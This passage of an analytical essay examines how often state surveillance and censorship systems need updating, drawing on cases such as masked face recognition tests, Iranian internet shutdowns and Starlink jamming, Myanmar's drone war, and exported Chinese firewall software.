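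McAdam's counts could exaggerate how quickly a tactic faded, because newspapers may cover sit-ins less once they become familiar. Protest activity could also have fallen because people were tired or had won what they wanted.

### Masks and face recognition

The coronavirus pandemic accidentally tested how well face recognition works without updates when people change their appearance. In 2020, people in much of the world began wearing masks against the virus, while most existing software had been trained on uncovered faces.

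The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 89 pre-pandemic face recognition algorithms on photographs of travellers at the US border, with masks added digitally. The algorithms compared each photograph with an unmasked one from an earlier application, at a setting that wrongly accepted no more than one impostor in 100,000. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) reported that the best algorithms failed to recognise about 0.3% of unmasked people and about 5% of those with the largest masks, which hid around 70% of the face. Some algorithms that missed fewer than 1% of unmasked faces missed between 20% and 50% of masked ones.

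Developers quickly improved their software's performance on masked faces. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, November 2020) covers 65 algorithms submitted since mid-March 2020. The median error rate on masked faces was about 25% lower than before the pandemic, and some developers had cut theirs by up to a factor of ten. The best algorithms missed between 2.4% and 5% of masked faces, roughly the level that the best software had reached on bare faces in mid-2017. Others that did well on bare faces still missed 10% to 40% of masked ones.

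Those algorithms are now old. By December 2023, the best algorithm in NIST's continuing test missed 0.60% of masked faces and 0.13% of unmasked ones, according to Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a summary by a participating company. That test allowed a tenth as many false matches as the 2020 figures did, so the improvement was larger than the miss rates alone show.

A more recent experiment gives an idea of how much retraining contributes. *Masked Face Recognition under Different Backbones* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the same networks for use at Chinese airports. An older version of one network scored 65% on masked faces. A version retrained without masked faces scored 73%, and one trained with them scored 85%. All three scored between 97% and 98% on bare faces. The researchers changed another training setting at the same time, so the masked photographs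 may not explain the whole gain.

A police force that stopped updating one of the best algorithms in early 2020 would still have recognised about 95% of masked people under NIST's conditions, which is probably above any threshold a ministry would set. A force with a worse algorithm could have failed to recognise half of them. Whether masks made an update necessary depended heavily on which software the police had bought. Developers could also largely deal with masks once, whereas jammer operators in Ukraine can keep changing their signals.

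Both frozen and updated software would do worse on the street than in NIST's test. NIST's travellers mostly looked at the camera, and the software only had to confirm who they claimed to be. Police looking for protesters have to search a large database using pictures of people who may be looking away. NIST did not test goggles, which many protesters wear against tear gas. Ngan and colleagues found that when both photographs showed a masked face, most algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches. Police would face this problem if they tried to match an unidentified masked person at one march to a masked person at another.

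Repeated protests could give even a poor recognition system more chances to identify people, but how much this helps depends on whether its failures are independent. A system that recognises a masked person half the time would identify about 97% of people who attended five marches if each march were an independent trial. However, Ngan and colleagues warned that a second attempt may not help when the failure comes from the algorithm itself, so a system that isn't updated might miss the same people every week.

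### What Chinese police bought after unrest

Procurement records give some idea of when police buy new face recognition. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, including political demands and threats as well as protests. They also searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for sales by 7,837 Chinese companies that make face recognition, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies.

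When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area usually centred on a city) was one standard deviation higher, its security agencies' purchases were about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the next quarter. That is roughly 18 more episodes of unrest and 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter. The increase then faded. To check that unrest was causing the purchases, Beraja and colleagues looked at unrest they could attribute to local weather and found a somewhat larger effect.

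The purchases seem to have reduced unrest. Weather that usually leads to more unrest did so less in places where the police had already bought more AI. A stock of AI one standard deviation larger reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, and by about half where police had bought cameras alongside it. AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that better governance explains the difference. However, the police chose where to buy, so the places could still have differed in other ways.

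Beraja and colleagues did not sort the contracts in a way that would show whether police made purchases after protests because protesters had learned to evade the old system. Most of the contracts were probably not first installations, since an average prefecture signing 1.7 a quarter would sign about 40 in six years. But a later contract could extend the same software to more streets. In August 2018, for example, a city police force in Heilongjiang province wanted to "increase the capacity" of its system, which had to cover at least 30 million people. This suggests the force wanted a larger system, and there is no sign that anybody had defeated the old one.

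The results on later unrest are weak evidence that the systems aged slowly. The researchers measured each prefecture's stock of systems by adding up its past purchases, so an old contract counted as much as a new one. If systems quickly became useless, that total should have predicted little. But purchases grew throughout the period, so much of the stock was only a few years old, and the companies may have been updating it under the original contracts.

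In the two years after a face recognition company won its first security contract from a place with recent unrest, it released about ten more software products than expected, an increase of nearly 50%. Some of these were for commercial customers. A regime with such an industry can get newer face recognition without employing the developers itself. At least 1,095 companies had won security contracts, so one company's refusal would probably have made little difference.

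### Hong Kong in 2019

On 9 June 2019, hundreds of thousands of people in Hong Kong marched against a bill that would have allowed the city to send suspects to mainland China for trial. Three days later, protesters surrounded the legislature and the police used tear gas and rubber bullets. The government suspended the bill on 15 June, but the protests continued with wider demands. Chenoweth observed in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that the movement had no leaders and that a brutal, mismanaged crackdown brought it more supporters.

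Protesters discussed tactics on an online forum and coordinated through the messaging service Telegram. They took the underground railway from one district to another, gathering and dispersing before the police could surround them. On 24 August the railway operator began closing stations ahead of protests, which made this much harder.

The authorities dealt faster with another tactic, a sit-in that protesters began at the airport on 9 August. On 12 August the airport cancelled its remaining departures. By 14 August it had a court order restricting protests, and its staff were turning away people without tickets.

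On 24 August 2019, protesters in Hong Kong cut down a "smart" lamp post that they suspected of recognising faces, though the government said it could not. The police first deployed water cannon the next day, and by 31 August they were adding blue dye to the water to mark people in the crowd. They had ordered the water cannon vehicles after the city's 2014 protests, much as Chinese police bought face recognition after unrest.

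On 4 October the government announced a ban on masks at public gatherings, which took effect at midnight. If people had obeyed it, the ban would have made older face recognition useful again without a code change, but thousands wore masks in defiance. A court struck the ban down on 18 November. The city's highest court upheld it in December 2020, but by then the government was requiring people to wear masks against the coronavirus.

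In mid-November 2019, the police used a cruder method that didn't require recognising anyone's face. They surrounded protesters at the Polytechnic University and arrested hundreds as they came out. Pro-democracy parties won local elections on 24 November. The pandemic then interrupted the protests, and large street protests did not return after Beijing imposed a national security law on 30 June 2020, with penalties of up to life in prison.

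Several of these responses took between a few days and a few weeks, about as fast as drone crews in Ukraine change their radios, but none clearly required new software. The authorities changed laws, closed stations, gave officers new orders and used equipment they already had. The pace of change in a street conflict can therefore be a poor guide to how often the machines used in it need updating. But Hong Kong had human commanders who could improvise. A police force made up of machines would need software flexible enough to accept unfamiliar orders, or engineers who could change it quickly.

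### Why fewer nonviolent campaigns succeed

Hong Kong's protesters changed tactics often but did not win the democratic reforms they wanted. Movements elsewhere have also been failing more often. Chenoweth studies campaigns to remove a national leader or win territorial independence, and counts a campaign as successful if it achieves its goal within a year of its peak. More than 40% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in each period from the 1960s until about 2010, with a high of 65% in the 1990s. Since 2010, fewer than 34% have succeeded.

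The data end in 2019, but the decline seems to have continued. The Ash Center's *Countering Autocratization*, an account of a 2025 meeting of activists and scholars, describes a sharp fall in the success of democracy movements in recent years. According to the center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, about 90% of mass movements for democracy have been defeated since 2010. That figure covers a different set of movements from Chenoweth's 34%, so comparing the two doesn't show how much further success has fallen.

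One possible explanation is that governments have learned to infiltrate movements, divide them, and provoke them into violence before they have broad support, as Chenoweth describes. Chenoweth finds little historical support for two other explanations, that today's surviving regimes are more entrenched and that the United States has become less willing to support democracy abroad. Governments do not seem to be winning through greater brutality. A Peace Science Digest summary of Chenoweth's earlier work reports that mass killings of nonviolent campaigners had become less frequent.

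Chenoweth mostly blames changes in the movements. The average campaign involved 2.7% of the population at its peak in the 1990s, compared with 1.3% since 2010. Movements also rely too much on demonstrations and too little on general strikes and mass civil disobedience, which disrupt a government more.

If governments are winning because they keep learning, a regime that stopped learning might start to lose. But if movements are failing because they are smaller and keep organising the same marches, an old system could remain adequate for years without updates. The success rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. They are also weak evidence about software, because informers do the infiltrating and the decline began before face recognition was common in policing.

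In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) give reason to be cautious about this field's statistics. They re-examined the influential claim, which Chenoweth helped establish, that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. They found misreported results and estimates that changed under modest, reasonable changes to the analysis. Their criticism concerns the comparison with violent campaigns, so it neither explains nor refutes the recent decline.

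### Slow experiments and fast copying

Arrests discourage protesters from trying new ways to evade surveillance, and they remove the people who have just learned that a method doesn't work. A protester whose disguise fails may not find out until a police interview, and may then be unable to warn anyone.

Police who keep recordings of a protest can benefit from a software update made long afterwards. Someone whose mask defeated the software in 2020 might be recognisable in the same video to 2023 software. A regime could go years without updating its system, bring in engineers once, and then search everything it had stored. Protesters would have to hide from software that did not exist when they marched, so evading recognition temporarily is worth less to them than evading a missile temporarily is to its target.

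But once a tactic works, protesters can share it by phone with thousands of people within hours, and a large crowd makes it harder for the police to arrest everyone who tries it. Protesters in Hong Kong held much of their discussion of tactics in public, so the police could read it too. A government can also slow the spread by shutting down the internet, at the cost described earlier.

Protesters may therefore adapt slowly for years and then very quickly. During an uprising, a crowd could try more disguises and routes in a month than dissidents had tried in the previous decade. As with internet filters, quiet years are then a poor guide to how often surveillance systems will need updates, especially for a ministry that has already replaced the officers who used to improvise.

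## What changes when dissidents get foreign help or weapons

The claim that repression needs few updates depends on the opponent being poor and unarmed. But dissidents with no money or weapons of their own can get help from well-paid engineers abroad, and people who start as peaceful protesters can later take up arms.

### How outside engineers speed up adaptation

Dissidents who test countermeasures risk prison, but engineers in another country can do much of this work safely and for a salary. They can send the result to every user as a software update, so nobody has to learn a new trick or pass it on. The government's system therefore loses its effect faster, even if the dissidents are as poor as before.

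The decay formula adds the effects of dissidents' and foreign helpers' efforts. If a filter starts at 90% effectiveness and its owner needs at least 45%, a decay rate of 0.01 a week from dissidents alone means it needs an update after about 69 weeks. If foreign engineers add 0.09 to that rate, the interval drops to about seven weeks.

The effect of losing foreign help depends on the kind of help. If engineers publish a way to disguise traffic, people can go on using it after the engineers lose their funding. But many circumvention tools also need servers abroad, which close when the money runs out. The government's filter then becomes more effective without any work by its own engineers.

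### Foreign-funded tools in the June 2025 shutdown

Censorship circumvention tools can keep some people online even during a severe internet shutdown. During its war with Israel in June 2025, Iran's government cut about 90% of international traffic but kept some channels open for banking, logistics and its own work. Psiphon, one of these tools, can switch between many kinds of connection, so it found some of the open channels. Miaan Group's *Iran's 'Stealth Blackout'* (2025), which several tool developers helped to write, reports that Psiphon kept nearly 1.5 million people connected at the height of the shutdown, about a third of its normal users in Iran.

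Other tools did worse. Data use per device on Lantern fell from 0.24 gigabytes on 12 June to 0.01 on 20 June, so those who connected could do little more than send text. Ceno, a browser whose users share pages they have already fetched, kept a few connections to the outside, so a page one person downloaded could spread to others inside the country.

The engineers' attempts to adapt during the shutdown mostly failed. Lantern's team tried a disguise on a channel that reportedly worked for Psiphon, but traffic hardly rose. BeePass, another tool, gave out access keys with various settings and tested them in several cities, but this made no significant difference. Lantern had moderate success with a method that reaches some sites without a relay. Lantern's traffic began to recover on 21 June mainly because the government was restoring connections. Over those few days, what engineers had built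 beforehand mattered far more than how quickly they could respond.

US officials give a higher estimate of the tools' reach. According to To Vima's *U.S. Smuggled Thousands of Starlink Terminals Into Iran After Protest Crackdown*, the State Department thinks about 20% of Iranians kept limited access through services it funded. In a country of 90 million, that would be 18 million people, or twelve times Psiphon's figure. The estimate may include people who connected only briefly during the twelve-day war, and it comes from the department that paid for the tools. Psiphon's count is probably a better guide to the worst days.

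U.S. funding for Psiphon then fell from $18.5 million in 2024 to about $5.9 million now, and its president said the company was struggling to pay for research and operations. The State Department also let funding lapse for two of the five VPN providers it supported in Iran, because senior officials had moved money to satellite terminals. One of those officials had argued in an August 2025 memo that VPNs are useless once a government shuts the internet down.

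The next shutdown, in January 2026, supported her point. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè 2026) found that no circumvention tool that relied on ordinary connections could work during the shutdown. Psiphon had 18.4 million active users in Iran that month, but it detected only 1,500 people using it over satellite after the shutdown began. More money for VPNs would hardly have changed this. The funding cuts are more likely to matter in ordinary months, when the government relies on its filter. Nobody appears to have measured how much more effective the cuts made the filter.

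### Starlink against Iran's jammers

Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, avoids the gateway where Iran blocks traffic because its terminals exchange signals directly with satellites. Civil rights groups have helped smuggle about 50,000 terminals into Iran since the 2022 protests, according to Aceto and colleagues. The terminals are illegal, and Miaan Group reports that a law passed during the 2025 war could expose their users to the death penalty.

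When the government cut the internet in January 2026, it also interfered with Starlink, though probably not by jamming the satellite signal itself. The electronic warfare specialist Thomas Withington says in *Is Starlink still the un-jammable panacea many had thought?* (Stephens, 2026) that the beam is so narrow that a jammer would have to be within about 20 metres of the antenna. Jamming GPS is much easier. Terminals used GPS to find their position, so they could point at the right satellite, and to keep time with it.

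Records from one terminal suggest that Iran also sent out false GPS signals. bne IntelliNews' *Iranian GPS spoofing targets Starlink terminals, new research shows* (2026) reports that the terminal detected 18 GPS satellites but rejected their signals as unreliable. It never had a stable connection in 24 minutes and lost 20 to 22% of its data packets, compared with less than 1% normally, though its user could still get some data through.

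Many news stories said that Starlink users were losing 80% of their data. Militarnyi's *Persian Tales of a Thousand and One Starlinks* traces this figure to a digital rights activist relaying anonymous reports from some areas. An Iranian group that promotes Starlink said that losses in Tehran were lower, and that work with Starlink's engineers had cut them from about 35% to about 10% within six days of the start of the shutdown. At that rate, the effect of the jamming halved about every three and a half days or faster. No weapon in Ukraine is known to have lost its effect that quickly.

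The speed is plausible because SpaceX's engineers had spent almost four years dealing with Russian jamming in Ukraine. Militarnyi credits the improvement in Iran to software that lets terminals find their position from Starlink's own satellites, though the article's author has worked with SpaceX on such problems and plainly admires the company. The improvement may also have been local or temporary. Aceto and colleagues date the heavy jamming from 11 January, and the terminal with 20% losses was in the news on 14 January. Still, Iran's engineers were up against some of the world's most experienced satellite engineers, and the Iranians who owned the terminals needed only to install an update.

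Jamming GPS can also hamper the government, since Withington points out that Iran's security forces probably need satellite navigation to coordinate their own response to protests. Iran also used interference in the war that began on 28 February. The Space Review reports that navigation disruptions had affected 1,100 vessels near the Strait of Hormuz by the end of April. Once dissidents have satellite terminals, a regime may need the same specialists for repression as for war.

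Starlink did not undo the January shutdown. There were 50,000 terminals for about 92 million people, or one for every 1,800. If ten people had shared each terminal, about half a percent of the population would have been online. That was enough people to send videos abroad but probably too few for protesters in different cities to keep track of one another.

### What Iranian officials say about Starlink

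On 5 October 2026 Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, who heads Iran's national cyberspace centre, said on state television that Iran had disabled Starlink terminals for the first time during the January protests. He did not name the technology, according to Noovo Info. The Azerbaijani report *Иран нацелился на Starlink* ("Iran takes aim at Starlink", Haqqin.az, 2026) adds that he described this as a test of one of several technologies and offered to share it with allied countries. Measurements from January support a claim of disruption in some places, but the only evidence for anything more is Aghamiri's statement.

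A deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, had sounded much less confident a few days earlier. He made the remark about having to cut the electricity in a crisis, and reportedly called Starlink's spread the final nail in the coffin of the state's control over the internet. Both statements can be true, since a government that can disable some terminals in Tehran may be unable to stop millions across the country. But both men had reasons to exaggerate. Aghamiri's claim may discourage people from buying terminals, and Digital Impact Lab thinks Hakami's was meant to do the same. It found no other official repeating his threat, and noted that terminals with batteries or generators might stay online through a power cut.

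Hakami's fear would become more realistic if people no longer needed terminals. Malloy (2026), in *Why A Starlink Test In Italy Has Iran's Internet Censors Worried*, describes a trial in which an ordinary smartphone on an Italian hilltop connected to the internet through Starlink, without mobile coverage, a dish or an external antenna. If that service worked in Iran, no one would need to smuggle in terminals, and police would have no dishes to look for on roofs. The government's nearly complete internet shutdown could become leaky even if its engineers changed nothing and its citizens learned no new skills.

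Phones lack a dish's narrow beam, so jammers might affect their satellite links from further away. The service would also have to carry traffic for large numbers of people, and a single connection on a hilltop does not test whether it can. Aceto and colleagues found no reports that anyone in Iran used satellite links to phones in January.

### Help that comes late, or stops

Foreign help often arrives after it would have mattered most. The United States sent about 6,000 Starlink terminals into Iran, its first direct shipment of them there, but only after the Iranian government had killed thousands of protesters and crushed the unrest. SpaceX acted sooner, with news on 13 January, five days after the internet shutdown, that it was giving Iranians free access, but this helped only people who already had a terminal.

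Dissidents also have little say over whether help continues. Aceto and colleagues warn that satellite access depends on the goodwill of one private company, SpaceX, which has no real competitor. They cite a Reuters investigation into an order by Elon Musk to shut off Starlink during a Ukrainian offensive. Stephens reports that in early 2026 SpaceX restricted its service over Ukraine to stop Russian forces from using terminals they had obtained illegally. The company can therefore cut off a chosen group of users, and a regime with something to offer SpaceX or Washington might persuade them to do this to its dissidents.

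Equipment can also fall into the regime's hands. In November 2026 Iran's foreign ministry called seized Starlink terminals legitimate spoils, according to Naharnet's *Iran calls seized Starlink devices 'spoils of war'* (2026). Its spokesman was responding to a Washington Post report that Iran's military had used Starlink after US forces disrupted its other communications, which he neither confirmed nor denied. SpaceX denied that Iran had used Starlink, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Denies Starlink Use by Iran as Dispute Escalates Over Terminals* (2026).

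Few opposition movements can expect help on this scale. The United States and Israel are enemies of Iran's rulers and had reasons to weaken them. A dictatorship on good terms with those countries would probably face fewer smuggled terminals. But some tools are available to anyone. When the internet went down in January, Iranians turned to apps that pass messages from phone to phone by Bluetooth, and one was downloaded more than 72,000 times in three days. Ugandans downloaded a related app before their election that month. Aceto and colleagues warn that researchers had found serious security flaws in this software. Ugandan officials claimed to have blocked it but gave no technical details.

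### Roadside bombs and jammers in Iraq

Insurgents in Iraq were much poorer than the American army they fought after 2003, but they had explosives and could watch what happened to each bomb. They set off many of their early roadside bombs by radio, using parts from car alarms, cordless phones and mobile phones. American troops fitted jammers to their vehicles to block the signals. The bombers moved to other frequencies, and the Americans changed their jammers to cover those too.

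Many bombers then replaced radio triggers with buried wires or pressure plates, which jammers cannot block. Others used infrared sensors triggered by engine heat. Troops responded by mounting a hot decoy on a pole in front of the vehicle to set off the bomb too early, and bombers adjusted their aim to hit further back. The United States spent billions of dollars on this contest against people who often used cheap, ordinary parts.

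The order of these moves is better known than their timing. No public record appears to track one type of jammer month by month, as Ukraine's assessments tracked the Excalibur shell, so the race can't be used to reliably estimate how often systems need updating. It does show that people with little money can still adapt quickly when they can keep testing.

An old jammer could remain useful after bombers had switched from radio to wire to set off their bombs. A wire leads soldiers to the person at the other end, who has to stay fairly close, whereas someone with a radio can be further away. If troops had removed their jammers because they no longer met radio bombs, the bombers could have gone back to radio. Counting the bombs a jammer stops would therefore underestimate its value, and could lead its owner to neglect it too soon.

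### An equation for the pace of attacks

Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Pattern in Escalations in Insurgent and Terrorist Activity*, published in *Science*, looked for a regular pattern in how insurgencies speed up. They recorded the days on which insurgents killed foreign soldiers in individual provinces of Afghanistan and Iraq, and measured the gaps between those days. The gaps roughly followed this equation:

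Tₙ = T₁ × n^(−b)

T₁ is the first gap between attacks, Tₙ is the nth, and b is the rate of escalation. If b is zero, attacks keep coming at the same pace. The larger b is, the faster the gaps shrink. Economists use a similar curve to describe how factories get quicker with practice.

Suppose the first gap is 100 days and b is 0.5. The second gap is then about 71 days, the fourth is 50 and the tenth is about 32. An army that updated its defences once a year would face six more deadly days in the first year and twelve in the second, so each update would have to last through more attacks than the one before.

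Johnson and colleagues explained the pattern as a race in which each side adapts to the other and the insurgents' lead determines how fast attacks increase. They also found that provinces with a long first gap tended to have a larger b, so a government could be wrong to take a quiet start as a sign of a weak opponent. But the relationship between the first gap and b may be partly arithmetic, because a gap of 100 days has more room to shrink than a gap of two.

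The equation describes how often attacks kill soldiers, not how fast a particular defence loses its effect. The gaps between fatal attacks can also shrink because insurgents recruit more people or because the army sends more patrols into their territory. The equation therefore can't predict when a jammer will need an update. It supports the more modest point that armed opponents learn with practice, so an interval between updates that was safe in the first year of a revolt may be too long in the third.

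### Drones in Myanmar

Myanmar is closer to the case of a regime fighting its own population. After the army seized power in February 2021, people first protested peacefully. Soldiers shot many of them, and within months opponents were forming armed groups, some of which fought alongside ethnic armies that had existed for decades. The new groups began dropping homemade bombs from commercial drones, and the junta later acquired jammers and more drones.

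Both sides in Myanmar now use methods familiar from Ukraine. Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region* reports that in September 2026 the Arakan Army, one of the country's ethnic armies, brought down the junta's attack drones and the large drones that carried food and ammunition to a besieged base. Its *Myanmar-Russia joint military drills signal need for resistance forces to stay alert* reports that the junta's joint exercise with Russia that July included anti-drone warfare. The junta therefore has foreign help too, which could reduce its need for its own engineers.

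*Myanmar's resistance is hunting junta helicopters at the landing zone* (Midgard OSINT Review, 2026) also describes resistance drone attacks in 2024, 2025 and 2026 on the helicopters that supply isolated garrisons. A drone costing a few hundred dollars only has to reach a rotor while the helicopter hovers or unloads. The junta has jammers, but fibre-optic drones like those in Ukraine would get past them. The review lists such drones as something to watch for, so they may not yet have been used against helicopters in Myanmar.

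These attacks have not stopped the flights. Resistance forces reportedly damaged or destroyed six of the helicopters between 2021 and 2026, though The Midgard OSINT Review has low confidence in the individual damage claims. The junta has used the helicopters, which Russia delivered between 1995 and 2013, to hold isolated positions, and it has regained ground in places. For at least two years, it has tolerated a known weakness in these old helicopters because losing one occasionally was better than abandoning the garrisons.

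Its air strikes seem to need even less updating. The drones threaten helicopters near the ground, but jets and even small gyrocopters continue to bomb. Militarnyi's *Myanmar Military Strikes Rebel-Held Areas, Killing 49 and Injuring More Than 90* (2026) reports a series of strikes in the west and east of the country in late November. Even an armed and skilled opponent can lack a defense against a particular weapon, and that weapon then remains highly effective without updates.

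A weapon that stays effective as it ages does not by itself give a regime control of the country. Myanmar's junta can bomb towns with old aircraft but can't govern them that way. YAC News' *Five years after the coup, Myanmar's resistance holds more than a third* (2026) reports the resistance's share of territory, although such estimates are uncertain when control shifts and overlaps. To succeed, the junta now has to retake territory, whereas before it had to keep crowds off the streets. Equipment that was good enough for the earlier task may be inadequate for this one, even if it works as well as ever.

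Myanmar's junta can also change its weapons for reasons other than the enemy's adaptation. In November 2026 it turned to small attack drones south of the border town of Myawaddy. Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026) attributes this to heavy infantry losses and to warnings from Thailand after stray artillery rounds landed on its territory. Artillery still worked, but using it so close to the border had become too risky.

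### Which kind of help shortens the interval most

Foreign engineering help probably shortens the update interval most for systems that filter, jam or read signals, because it directly increases how fast dissidents adapt. In Tehran it seems to have reduced the effect of jamming within days. But the help has to reach people. In June 2025 skilled engineers could do little for users whose connections the government had already cut, and in January 2026 the shortage of terminals did more than the jammers to keep the shutdown effective.

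Foreign weapons mainly change what a regime needs its systems to do. They can turn police work into a war, which requires more capable systems and gives the regime new equipment to maintain. But the regime needs more frequent updates only for systems that the weapons, or the people carrying them, can affect. In Myanmar, for example, the contest between the junta and its armed opponents moves quickly for drones but very slowly for jets.

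Money matters mainly because it buys skill, equipment and practice. Iraqi bombers operated with little money, and Iranians with none to spare could use Psiphon, a tool for evading internet censorship, because foreigners paid for the servers. A regime therefore has little reason to expect long intervals between system updates just because its population is poor, if somebody richer wants to help. These judgements rest on a few cases in which the causes overlap. For example, some of Iraq's insurgents had Iranian support, so they did not develop all their skill themselves.

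A regime can estimate the chance of outside help to some extent. Powerful enemies, open borders and many exiles with technical skills make such help more likely. The timing is much harder to predict. Myanmar's generals, for example, faced unarmed crowds in February 2021 and armed groups by the middle of the year.

Foreign help can abruptly end a long interval between updates, even when it arrives late. If foreign engineers join in week 30, the filter that dissidents alone would wear down in 69 weeks is still about 67% effective at that point, but it falls below its 45% threshold about four weeks later. If such help had a one in five chance of beginning each year, the chance of it coming before the 69 weeks were up would be about one in four. The ministry could therefore dismiss its engineers too early even if it had measured its population's skills perfectly.

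## Whether rarer updates would let a regime dismiss its engineers

A ministry could know exactly how often its software needs updating and still not know whether it can do without engineers. Suppose its internet filter usually runs for ten years before it needs new code. The ministry wouldn't know whether it would get any warning that an update was needed, or whether it could hire anyone in time who understood the software.

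### One repair in ten years

Suppose a surveillance system runs without updates and has a 10% chance each year of a failure that only an engineer can fix. The chance that it gets through ten years without such a failure is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 65% over ten years and about 88% over 20.

An army that needs a code change every month needs 120 changes in ten years, while the domestic system needs one on average. But a ruler who wants to dismiss his engineers for good has to consider the chance that he will need them even once. Over ten years, that chance is still 65% for the domestic system, compared with near certainty for the army. To have a 90% chance of ten years without a failure, he would need a system that fails in only about 1% of years.

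Saving money is a poor reason to take this risk. Suppose the engineers cost $2 million a year and could prevent all the damage from a failure. If the risk of failure is 10% a year, they are worth keeping when a failure would cost more than $20 million. Iran's second internet shutdown of 2026 cost an estimated $40 million a day, so a failure that forced a similar country offline for one day would justify their salaries. A ruler who dismisses them anyway accepts an expected loss larger than the savings in order to remove people he fears.

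The example also assumes that failures happen at random, but they probably cluster in crises, when more people are trying to get past the system. The ministry would then be recruiting engineers during an uprising, and they would know why it needed them.

A government does have one advantage over an army. If it can tolerate the disruption, it can use a coarse tool such as an internet shutdown while it looks for help, whereas an army whose air defences have stopped working can't pause the war while it hires someone.

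### Who can repair an old filter

Leaked files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells filtering systems to other governments, give some idea of who can do such repairs. In September 2025 activists published about 600 gigabytes of files, including source code, work logs and internal messages, from Geedge and MESA, a related laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* quotes MESA's account of its own history. Seven people formed the team in January 2012, and a component called SAPP went into large-scale use in 2014. About ten years later, SAPP was still at the core of the leaked software, but its users still had access to one of the original seven, who had become Geedge's chief technology officer. Engineers also kept working on the software around SAPP, so its age doesn't show that it could have run without updates.

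Outsiders can learn an unfamiliar system if they have its code. Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) built and ran their own copy of Geedge's main product for *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*. Their team of 17 presented the results 11 months after the leak, although getting the copy to run presumably took only part of that time. A regime that had kept its source code and documents could probably train new engineers eventually, but even a few months might be too long during an uprising.

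Messy software makes it harder for a regime to dismiss its engineers. *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* (Cimpanu, 2026) quotes researchers describing a "patchwork development process", with code copied from several third parties. In one case, upgrading the database that the filter uses to recognise apps caused SAPP to restart. A clerk could not have found out why, even though adding apps to a database sounds like clerical work.

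People who know only part of a system can also make a fault worse. Justice For Myanmar's *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025) describes a failure at Mytel, a mobile operator partly owned by Myanmar's military. On 29 April 2024, Mytel had trouble with network links connected to the new Geedge filter. Without telling anyone, its engineers removed some of the links from the device that feeds traffic to the filter, and they lost control of their traffic management. Staff from the government's cyber security centre had to meet them the next day. The failure did not depend on anyone trying to evade the filter, though operators were still installing it at the time, and a system that has run for years may fail less often.

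### What Geedge sells

A regime can avoid employing many engineers by paying a foreign company to do the work. The main product of the Chinese company Geedge, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, is hardware and software for telecommunications networks that inspects internet traffic and can block websites, apps and circumvention tools. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports that Kazakhstan was Geedge's first foreign government client. The company began work in Ethiopia around 2021, during the Tigray war, and in Pakistan in 2023. In Myanmar it ran a trial in 2022, and the junta publicly began blocking VPNs at the end of May 2024. InterSecLab, a group that analysed the leak, found one more client country that it could not identify.

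Geedge's terms for Myanmar show how a regime can have frequent updates without its own developers. According to a Geedge document that Justice For Myanmar examined, the software came with a free three-year warranty that included monthly system updates and visits by Geedge technicians. After that, the ministry was expected to buy a support package that would place two Geedge engineers in the country. Geedge's training for government staff included a two-day course on how the system worked, how to read its logs and how to block VPNs. The course might have taught staff to operate the filter, but two days is hardly enough to learn to rewrite it.

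The division of labour closely follows the difference between list changes and code changes. *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) explains that local staff can use a simple interface to choose which VPNs and other circumvention tools to block or allow. Geedge keeps the underlying software to itself and updates it remotely from China. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues) found few explicit blocklists in the leak because these are sensitive customer data, which is consistent with clients managing their own.

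OSnews' *China is selling its Great Firewall censorship tools to countries* says that client governments can also ask Geedge to concentrate on particular capabilities. Features that Geedge has tested inside China can reach foreign clients as software updates. The company also keeps a shared database of servers that people use to get round its filters. If engineers identify a server in Pakistan, Myanmar can block it almost immediately. One team's work can therefore serve several governments, so each needs fewer engineers than it would alone.

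Older internet filters changed less after they were installed. In The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall* (2025), Keith McManamen, an analyst at Psiphon, says internet providers used to buy off-the-shelf software, enter a simple list of banned sites and leave it like that. Now, he says, a government pays a company directly to bring in a team. McManamen was arguing for more funding for tools such as Psiphon's, but the leaked files from Geedge, the Chinese company, support his account of the newer approach. According to the newspaper, they show employees taking apart popular circumvention tools to find ways to block them. These governments would have had little reason to pay for this work if filters that were never updated had been good enough.

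### When Sandvine left Pakistan

Pakistan is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a supplier's engineers leave. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) traces the first version of the country's Web Monitoring System to 2018, when it used technology from Sandvine, a Canadian company. Sandvine left Pakistan in 2023 amid growing scrutiny of its work there, according to The Globe and Mail. The United States put Sandvine on a sanctions list in February 2024 and removed it that October, after the company had left several dozen countries and promised to focus on democracies.

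Geedge quickly replaced Sandvine. Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025) found that the early version of the new system reused Sandvine's equipment, along with American devices for tapping fibre-optic cables. A Pakistani company, A Hamson, had supplied the old system and helped install and maintain the new one. By 8 December 2023, an internal document listed several working sites and 650,000 blocked addresses. Sandvine, which now calls itself AppLogic Networks, said that any reused hardware was ordinary equipment with no special capability of its own.

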